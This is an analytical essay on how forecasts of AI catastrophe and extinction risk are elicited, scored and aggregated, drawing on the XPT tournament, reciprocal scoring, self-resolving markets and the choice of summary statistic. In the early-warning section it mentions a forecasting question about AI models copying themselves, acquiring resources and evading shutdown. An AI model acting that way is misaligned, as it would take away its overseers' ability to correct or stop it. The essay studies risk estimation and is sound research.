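Few people bet directly on the end of the world, but how much they save depends partly on whether they expect to be alive to spend the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to look for evidence of beliefs about AI in financial markets. If people expected AI to make them much richer, they would want to borrow against that future income. If they expected it to kill them, they would see little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates to attract lenders.

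A simplified version of the standard formula shows the size of the effect. A saver gives up a dollar today in return for 1 + r dollars next year, which she can enjoy only if she survives. For small numbers, the rate that makes this worthwhile is approximately

r = ρ + γg + h,

where ρ is her impatience, g is the growth of her spending, h is the annual chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as she gets richer. With an impatience of 1%, growth of 1.5% and a γ of 1, the rate is 2.5%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would raise it to 3.5%. Growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%, even without any risk.

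In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. This method has an advantage over extinction markets because people decide now how much to save, and nobody has to collect a payout after a catastrophe. Since expecting either extinction or explosive growth would raise rates, low rates are evidence against both.

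How much low interest rates count as evidence depends on the risk estimate in question. If most investors believed there was a 50% chance of extinction by 2030, annual rates would rise by about 20 percentage points, which would be obvious. But the "concerned" participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which would add only about 0.3 points if the risk were spread evenly over the years. Our forecaster's 0.1% over four years would add 0.025 points. Ordinary changes in inflation fears or government borrowing could easily hide either increase. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect imminent extinction, but they provide very little evidence about smaller or more distant risks.

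The growth half of the argument has also drawn criticism. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't a single thing. This matters if AI brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. If someone expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2040, a dollar in 2040 may be worth more to her than a dollar today, even if she'll be richer by then. That gives her a reason to save more, which would push rates down. The objection doesn't affect the argument from extinction risk, which doesn't depend on what money will buy.

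Another doubt is whether people who fear extinction behave as the formula assumes. Caplan says that he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and suggests that they don't take their own view seriously. But they may take it seriously and still not borrow. A person who gives extinction a 50% chance still has a 50% chance of having to live with her debts, and her income limits how much banks will lend her. She may also prefer to spend money on preventing the catastrophe, as Colbourn did. Whatever the reason, if even the most worried people don't save less or borrow more, interest rates can't reflect their fears.

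Investors who think markets underestimate the risk of extinction can try to profit before any catastrophe by betting against long-term bonds. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2% to 3%, its price falls by about 25%. An investor who had bet against the bond could collect her gain at once, while the money was still useful. This gives well-informed pessimists a reason to push rates towards their own estimate, whereas a market for extinction shares gives them no such reason. But the trade pays only if other investors become worried soon enough. Someone who correctly predicts extinction in 2045, but whose fears nobody else shares until 2044, would lose money on it for almost two decades.

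## Scoring without waiting for the outcome

A reward paid within days keeps its value whether or not AI later causes a catastrophe. To pay that early, an organiser has to score forecasts against something other than the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring them against the forecasts of other skilled people.

The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. The members of each group research the question and discuss it together. Each forecaster then predicts the other group's median forecast, and is paid more the smaller the squared gap between her prediction and that median.

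Suppose our forecaster thinks the other group is well informed and trying to be accurate. Her best guess at their answer is then her best guess at the truth, so she reports 0.1%. If everyone in both groups thinks this way, nobody gains by reporting anything other than their best guess at the truth.

Less useful outcomes can be just as stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all enter zero without doing any work, all enter 100 million after a quick search, or all enter 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who gives a different number loses the prize. To rule out the low-effort answers, the researchers assume that at least one forecaster always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work expects the rest to reach the same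 answer. That last assumption is hard to accept for AI risk, given how little the two sides in FRI's adversarial collaboration converged.

The researchers' formal model shows what happens when a forecaster expects others to disagree with her. It uses the other forecasters' average instead of their median, and her best report is

(α × her belief + π × the average she expects) / (α + π),

where α measures how much she cares about being right and π how much the prize matters to her. The model gives forecasters no shared starting opinion, so each expects the others' average to match her own belief, and she reports honestly. But suppose our forecaster believes 0.1%, expects an average of 1%, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth. She will report 0.91%.

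Private information creates the same temptation, because evidence that the other group lacks won't move its median. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large groups help less with an argument that most people read and reject. Karger and colleagues also suggest requiring visible contributions to the group's discussion and keeping its membership secret, to discourage laziness and collusion.

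### Two early tests

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the method on ten quantities that would become known on 30 June, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in New York. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online gave five percentiles for each quantity. The researchers had randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, a random draw decided the winners.

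The researchers compared each person's middle estimates with the outcomes and expressed the errors in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower scores are better. The median score was −0.53 for people rewarded on outcomes, −0.52 for people rewarded on the panel's forecasts and −0.34 for the control group. The 17 superforecasters had a median of −0.87.

When the researchers scored all five percentiles, the group rewarded on outcomes did slightly better than the reciprocal group, at −0.61 against −0.51. But their measure added up the squared distances between the outcome and each percentile, which favours narrow ranges. A forecaster could lower her expected error by entering almost the same number five times. The typical range in the group rewarded on outcomes was narrower on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two. The gap is therefore weak evidence that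 reciprocal scoring produces worse forecasts of extremes.

In an earlier tournament, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters answered questions that nobody could ever settle. They predicted US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then assuming that the government immediately adopted one of 13 policies. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths avoided in 2020.

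The forecasters agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. Their pooled median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by 15% on average. A difference of that size would turn 0.1% into 0.115%, which hardly matters. But forecasters of AI risk have reason to expect much larger disagreements than forecasters of a pandemic already under way.

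### How the XPT worked

FRI used reciprocal scoring in the XPT. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. FRI rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better.

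For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, explains that those who predicted the two groups most accurately received the highest reciprocal scores. Separating the answers removes the temptation in the formula above. Our forecaster can enter 0.1% as her own view and 12% as her prediction for the experts without lowering her score. The drawback is that the reciprocal score rewards only her predictions of other people's answers, so the organiser has to hope that making them requires her to think about AI as well.

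The table gives median forecasts for each group and for the fifth of its members with the best reciprocal scores.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2030 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.088% |
| AI experts (29 or 30) | 0.35% | 12% | 0.02% | 3% |
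| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.24% |

The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times the superforecasters', but for 2030 it was 35 times as high. In percentage points, the gap was larger for 2100, at almost 10 points, than for 2030, at a third of a point.

### Accuracy or conformity

Among both experts and superforecasters, people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. FRI considers it plausible that reciprocal scores, which rate these predictions, reflect accuracy, in which case the lower estimates deserve more weight. But people might also score well because they hold typical opinions and assume that others share them.

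Simple conformity doesn't fit the table very well. If holding typical opinions were enough to predict well, the best predictors' own forecasts should have been close to their group's median. But on AI extinction by 2100, the top superforecasters were at less than a quarter of their group's median, and the top experts were at less than a tenth of theirs, although five experts are too few to rely on.

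Familiarity with one another seems to explain the superforecasters' higher scores better than a general talent for judging risks. Hadshar notes that they scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. A general talent should have helped with both groups. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues add that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. That mistake lowered the scores of people with high estimates whether or not they were right about AI.

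A more direct test became possible when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in a September 2025 report, which it summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

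| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results all reflect the same surprise about language models. If we treat them as a single event, with the average probabilities, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 2.5 to 1 on questions of this kind. If the results were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1.

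The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

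FRI found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risks. This weakens the case for treating reciprocal scores as a sign of accuracy. If people with good reciprocal scores gave low estimates of risk because they were more accurate, accuracy should correlate with low estimates at least as strongly as reciprocal scores do. The evidence is limited, though, because 38 questions measure accuracy imprecisely, and skill at forecasting benchmarks may have little to do with skill at forecasting catastrophes. For now, a good reciprocal score seems to show that someone knows how superforecasters think, which is not a good reason to prefer that person's estimates of AI risk.

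More questions resolve in 2030, but some will be much more informative than others. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and experts at 0.35%, so if none has happened by then, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

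### Where the limits return

Reciprocal scoring removes the survival problem but brings back some of the earlier limits. A median doesn't depend on how far above or below it the other forecasts are. Suppose a forecaster has found strong evidence that the risk is 5%, but expects the other group to miss it and give a median of 0.1%. In the original design, her best report is 0.1%, so the organiser never learns of her evidence. In the XPT's version, she can enter 5% as her own forecast, but she earns nothing for being right.

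When opinion is divided, the target can also depend on a single person. If 26 members of a group of 51 say 0.1% and 25 say 20%, the median is 0.1%. If one of the 26 switches to 20%, the median becomes 20%.

The way the organiser measures distance also affects which questions forecasters have reason to work on. Suppose the other group's median is 0.1% on one question and 12% on another, and a forecaster predicts 0.01% and 15%. With errors in percentage points, the squared error on the second question is about 1,100 times as large as on the first, so she has almost no reason to work on the first. If the organiser uses log odds instead, ln(p / (1 − p)), a tenfold error gets nearly the same penalty at any small probability, and the squared error on the first question is about 80 times as large as on the second.

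The choice also changes what a forecaster should predict when she is unsure. If she thinks the other group's median is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, her best prediction is 0.505% when the organiser measures errors in percentage points, and about 0.1% when he uses log odds. Log odds are clearly better for catastrophes, but they are infinite at zero, so the organiser again needs a report floor, set far below any median he expects. A floor of 0.1% would have made the XPT's forecasts for AI extinction by 2030 useless, since both groups' medians were lower.

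### Early warnings and conditional trees

Forecasters can also earn rewards for predicting events that might precede a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends sets of early warning questions, each closely related to the long-run risk but not to the others. It also proposes "shadowing" every long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days.

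Suppose our forecaster gets her 0.1% by multiplying a 1% chance that a particular warning sign appears within two years by a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. If $100 is staked on the Brier score, reporting 10% instead of 1% for the sign costs her 81 cents on average. That is a hundred times what the same tenfold error would cost her on the catastrophe itself, and the organiser can pay her while money is still useful. But he can test the 10% only if the sign appears, and then only by waiting to see whether a catastrophe follows.

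In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a way to find good warning questions. Experts draw a simplified network of events and estimate how much each event would change the probability of a final outcome. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists, and the final outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast that outcome, the four most informative earlier events, and the risk of extinction with and without each event.

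FRI's adversarial collaboration shows how little such questions may settle. One concerned whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Their estimate if it doesn't happen, r, must then satisfy

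0.1% = 1% × 1% + 99% × r,

so r is about 0.091%. The likely result would hardly move them. Between the sceptics and the concerned group there was an initial gap of about 25 percentage points, and the best of the short-term questions would close only about one point of it on average.

The XPT's follow-up survey supports the same conclusion. Among those who responded, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, a ninefold gap. When FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, still a sixfold gap. The follow-up defined extinction less precisely, but most of the disagreement evidently concerns what happens after such AI exists, which early warning questions about AI progress can't resolve.

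### Markets that settle themselves

Reciprocal scoring collects forecasts from separate groups, but someone must then combine them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that both collects and combines forecasts. It is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

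The simplest such method pays two people for agreeing, and it doesn't work well. Suppose both start from a 1% probability of catastrophe, and each privately receives one piece of evidence that points the right way 90% of the time. Someone with reassuring evidence should then believe 0.11%, and someone with alarming evidence 8.3%. But each knows that the other probably received reassuring evidence and might have received alarming evidence. Someone who believes 0.11% therefore expects the other's belief to be 0.94% on average, and someone who believes 8.3% expects 1.5%. If the payment falls in proportion to the squared gap between their reports, each maximizes their expected payment by reporting that average, assuming the other is honest. Beliefs that differ 74-fold become reports that differ less than twofold, and if the other person reasons in the same way, both reports move still closer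 to 1%.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' market, forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier reports. After each new report there is a small, fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who changed the market's estimate from p₀ to p receives

r ln(p / p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)).

If our forecaster moves the market from 1% to 0.1% and it closes at 0.1%, she gets 0.0067 points. She would expect to gain the same amount from this correction under the ordinary log score, but here she doesn't have to wait for the deadline. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because they would otherwise have too much influence over the closing probability used to calculate their payment.

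Influence is a problem because two people who agree on an extreme probability earn more than two who agree on a moderate one, so a forecaster may exaggerate to move the final forecast. The market relies on later forecasters, who bring their own evidence, to outweigh the exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between a forecaster's belief and the final forecast she should expect. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, 20 later forecasters guarantee a gap below 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of our forecaster's 0.1%. If it is right only 55% of the time, which seems closer to the truth for AI catastrophe, the same guarantee requires about 1,400 forecasters. Even limiting the gap to one percentage point, which would be small enough for an election, requires about 460 at that accuracy.

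The proof that the method elicits honest forecasts also assumes that everyone is rational, cares only about the average payment and started from the same prior, and that their evidence is independent given the true outcome. Such people would end up agreeing if they saw one another's forecasts. Four months of discussion in the XPT barely changed either side's forecasts, so at least one of the assumptions fails for AI risk. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that tail probabilities may be hard to elicit, and they call experiments the most important next step.

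There is little evidence so far. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The review notes that this doesn't support self-resolving markets, which openly settle on their own prices, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the outcomes. It compares self-resolving markets to bubbles without fundamental value. In a laboratory experiment with a simpler design, however, people traded in a self-resolving market much as they did in an ordinary one, apparently taking the question at face value.

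In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for scoring methods under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk. They found that no existing method achieves this without strong assumptions. Converting scores into lottery tickets solves the problem, but often makes the scores less sensitive to the quality of people's answers. Their own method keeps more of that sensitivity, but it guarantees that honesty is best only for questions where each person's evidence takes one of two forms.

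*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A model's answer earns points if seeing it helps a panel of judges predict what other models will answer. The paper proves that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no model gains by being the only one to deviate. But if only one model has noticed a real danger, it would earn little for reporting it, because its answer doesn't help the judges predict the other models' answers.

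## Combining the estimates and checking for distortion

Most published estimates combine many people's answers, and a limit can affect one way of combining them far more than another. Suppose our forecaster is one of five people who believe the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% respectively. The table summarises their beliefs and then the reports that would maximise their expected log score with either a 1% report floor or a loss cap of −4.61, which also takes effect at 1%.

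| Summary | Beliefs | Reports with the floor | Reports with the loss cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Mean | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2% |

Four of the five people report 1% with the floor but zero with the cap, because the cap makes zero the best report for any belief below 2.68%. Two organisers could therefore ask the same five people and publish medians of 1% and 0% if one used the floor and the other used the cap.

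The mean barely moves because the person whose estimate is 10% contributes nine-tenths of it. If she doubled her estimate to 20%, the mean would rise from 2.2% to 4.2%, the geometric mean would rise only from 0.1% to 0.11%, and the median would not change.

### Which summary suits which decision

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know the expected number of deaths, which rises in proportion to the probability. If it considers each of the five estimates equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, which implies about 18 million expected deaths, compared with 800,000 for the median.

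The median better describes what a typical expert thinks. It also protects against careless answers, and a floor doesn't change it as long as more than half of the beliefs lie above the floor.

The geometric mean suits forecasters who have seen the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends removing badly calibrated outliers first, or using the median if that isn't possible. An earlier version of its advice was to take the geometric mean of probabilities instead of odds on Metaculus data, because this pulls the result towards zero, but the advantage disappeared when its author repeated the test. For our five forecasters, the geometric mean is 0.100% using probabilities and 0.102% using odds.

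### Answers at a limit

Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. With the 1% floor, four of the five answers are censored and mean "1% or less", so the median is also "1% or less" and the mean lies between 2% and 2.8%. The geometric mean could be anything up to 1.6%. With the loss cap, a zero from someone who follows the incentive means "below 2.68%", so the mean lies between 2% and 4.1%.

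Extreme dates also need care when forecasts are combined. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), some participants explained in a comment box that their extreme answers meant "never", so averaging those answers as dates would misrepresent their views.

If most answers are above a scale's minimum, they can be used to roughly estimate the beliefs that fall below it. On Metaculus' question about extinction before 2100, the median in January 2025 was 1% and a quarter of the forecasts were above 8%. If the logarithms of the forecasts followed a bell curve, about 23% of people would have put the probability below the site's minimum of 0.1%, and one in twenty would have put it below 0.006%. The 23% is consistent with the share of forecasts at or near the minimum, which was roughly one in four. The 0.006% is a guess, since the site has no data to confirm it.

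### What to do with zeros

A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Neyman avoids this by defining this kind of average only for probabilities above zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from language models, sets the combined forecast to 0% under every method if any forecast is 0% and none is 100%.

FRI's own software replaces zeros with the 5th percentile of the nonzero forecasts before calculating a geometric mean, as Hickman and Jacobs (2023) explain in *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*. This is reasonable when zeros are rare, but it fails badly on our five capped reports. The only nonzero report is 10%, so the program would replace all four zeros with 10% and return 10%. The same five reports can therefore produce 0%, 2% or 10%, depending on how they are combined.

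The XPT's forecasts of AI extinction by 2030 are a real example of the problem. The superforecasters' median was one in a million. Their lowest forecast was zero at every stage, and their highest in the first stage was 21.9%. Among 88 people, one answer of 21.9% adds 0.25 percentage points to the mean, about 2,500 times the median. The geometric mean depends on what number the analyst substitutes for the zeros. If five of the 88 had answered zero, substituting one in a trillion instead of one in a billion would lower the geometric mean by about a third. The median would be the same in both cases, so it is the safest summary here, provided that the organiser also publishes the number of zeros.

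*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* excludes forecasts of zero from its averages, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, though it assumes these forecasters meant "astronomically low". Excluding them removes the most optimistic forecasters and so raises the average. For AI extinction by 2100, 7 of 163 forecasts were zero. The geometric mean is 0.0055% a year without them, and would be about 0.0038% if they were included using FRI's default replacement for zeros.

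Some participants who answered zero may have meant exactly zero. One participant later recalled a teammate who thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. MacKay mentions "Cromwell's rule", which says that nobody should give a probability of exactly zero. A form could follow this rule by rejecting zero and accepting any positive number, however small.

### How many outcomes separate 0.1% from 1%

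Better summaries cannot show which of the five is right. For that, an organiser needs outcomes. Suppose two forecasters answer many independent questions about rare events, and one always reports 0.1% and the other always 1%. Each event that doesn't happen favours 0.1% by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each event that happens favours 1% by a factor of ten. The average evidence per question, in natural logarithms, is

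0.01 × ln 10 − 0.99 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0141 if 1% is right, and

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) − 0.001 × ln 10 ≈ 0.0067 if 0.1% is right.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total log-likelihood ratio of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by these averages gives about 210 questions if 1% is right and about 445 if 0.1% is right. Distinguishing 3% from 30% at the same odds takes about 6 questions if 30% is right and 12 if 3% is right.

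These are averages, and individual results can differ widely from them by chance. If the 1% forecast is right, there is a 12% chance that none of the 210 events happens, and the evidence would then favour the wrong forecaster by almost 7 to 1. With 1,000 questions, the evidence favours the right forecaster by at least 20 to 1 more than nine times in ten.

Mistakes in recording outcomes can also distort the evidence. If an organiser wrongly records one outcome in 200, she can expect about two false "yes" answers among 445 questions, enough to tip the evidence towards 1% even if none of the events happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that such errors can give a forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities a better log score than one who reports the truth.

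Ordinary significance tests can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If nothing happens in 100 questions, a forecaster who reports 0.1% beats one who reports 1% by the same 0.009 points on every question. Because the difference never varies, it would look overwhelmingly significant in a test that divides its average by its variation. Yet the evidence favors 0.1% over 1% by only about 2.5 to 1, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no events in 100 questions if 1% is right.

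Coelho (2026, *Comparing tail forecasts*) proved a similar result for forecasts of ranges and quantiles. The effective sample size is the number of outcomes that fall beyond the forecasts, not the number of forecasts. When such outcomes are scarce, the standard Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which forecaster is better. Coelho compared risk models for seven stock indices over periods of 250 trading days. The ranking on the remaining days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model and 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one.

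### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. No past event resembles AI extinction closely enough to justify a probability, as past accidents do for insurers. There is also no theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids. That leaves a forecaster's judgment, which a sceptic has reason to trust only if the forecaster's record shows skill. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can show skill at judging tail risks.

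They support this with a thought experiment in which forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly, while G never reports less than 1%. Each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

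Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events obscures the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. A similar approximation then gives about 110,000 questions for the log score and 80,000 for the Brier score. If every question concerned such an event, about 1,100 and 800 questions would be enough, respectively.

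Overestimates of tail risk are therefore detectable in principle, but only with a large collection of rare events, not an ordinary track record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical set of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. Someone gets a better score, about 0.10, by being moderately good at the even-odds questions while knowing nothing about the rare events.

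Skill at predicting other rare events may also not carry over to AI. In the only direct evidence from the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-run risks. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody has shown whose estimate of AI extinction risk to trust, though their argument about scoring rules is too strong.

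If a forecaster thinks risks of 0.01% and 1% are equally plausible, her best report under any proper scoring rule is their mean, 0.505%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score penalizes underestimates so severely that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should report the higher end of her range. They acknowledge in a footnote that proper rules reward the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people understand by a "true belief", but the mean is the right number for calculating expected deaths.

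Leaving out the numbers can also mislead readers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. Harvard Kennedy School quotes Tetlock's example of "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how much such vagueness reduces accuracy by rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Rounding to seven equal bins made superforecasters' Brier scores 40% worse on average and all forecasters' scores 2% worse. This is good evidence that precise numbers carry information about events a few months away. The evidence is weaker for tiny probabilities, because rounding forecasts below 15% slightly improved the typical score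 across all forecasters, though it worsened superforecasters' scores.

People also disagree about what governments should do without a reliable estimate, which is a separate question. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if the estimates are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This is a principle about legitimate government, so better forecasts could not settle whether it is right.

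A wide range of estimates can still help a government see which policy decisions depend on whose estimate is right. Our five forecasters' estimates imply that a measure that halves the risk of catastrophe would prevent between 4,000 and 40 million expected deaths. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if the measure would be worth its cost for 4,000 lives. But if it would be worthwhile only for millions, the decision depends on which forecaster the government believes, and readers can't tell that from a published median.

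### Should underestimates cost more?

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock opposed rules that punish underestimates more heavily. Such rules can greatly inflate forecasts. Suppose an organiser uses a proper rule but multiplies every score by ten if the event happens. The best report then changes as it would if the reward were worth ten times as much after a catastrophe (v = 10). Our forecaster would report 0.99% instead of 0.1%, and someone who believes the probability is 30% would report 81%. Public attention can have a similar effect. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes how forecasts get outsized attention after extreme events such as the 2008 financial crisis, which makes people who always predict calamity look more accurate than skilled forecasters.

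A rule can treat the two outcomes very differently and still be proper. MacKay gives the example of paying an earthquake forecaster 1 − p if there is no earthquake and 1 − p + ln p if there is one. If she usually reports one in a million, she receives almost the full payment when there is no earthquake, but an earthquake lowers it by nearly 14 times that amount. She still maximizes her expected payment by reporting the probability she believes, so the rule doesn't encourage her to err on the side of caution.

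*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends applying caution in the decision rather than in the forecast. A minister who considers deaths in a global catastrophe ten times as bad as other deaths can multiply our forecaster's 800,000 expected deaths by ten. If the forecaster has already inflated her report tenfold, the minister will unknowingly repeat the adjustment.

A policymaker who ignores any risk below 1% would disregard both our forecaster's honest report and the five forecasters' true median of 0.1%. A 1% floor would raise that median to the policymaker's threshold without any new evidence about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would rather educate such policymakers, but they predict that people who consider the danger imminent will be the most willing to overstate it and to insist that the overstated numbers are their true beliefs.

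Reporting a 0.1% estimate as 0.1% is better than inflating it to 1%, even for someone whose only aim is to prevent catastrophes. Policymakers who learn that forecasters routinely inflate estimates this way have a reason to ignore a 1% estimate, even from a forecaster who means it.

### Checking a published estimate

A reader can find most distortions by asking six questions.

1. What limits applied? Look for a report floor, a loss cap and the ends of any question range, including limits that analysts added later. To calculate log scores, Friedman and colleagues had to change every forecast of 0% or 100%, which made up 19% of their data, to 1% or 99%.
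2. How many answers were at a limit? If more than half were at the floor, the median is only an upper bound. Zeros need a separate count.
3. How did people answer? Whole percentages, wide bins and lists of rare events can each shift a small probability by a factor of ten or more.
4. What did people earn, and when? A prize for first place or a payment after the catastrophe can make zero the best report.
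5. Which summary did the organiser publish? A mean far above the median shows that a few high answers matter a great deal, and a geometric mean needs an explanation of what happened to the zeros.
6. Does the result survive a rerun under different limits? With the raw answers, this takes minutes. A 1% floor would raise the XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.38% to 1% and leave the experts' 3% unchanged, so the gap between them would shrink from eightfold to threefold. A rerun of old answers can only make limits tighter. To find out what people would have said under looser ones, the organiser has to ask again.
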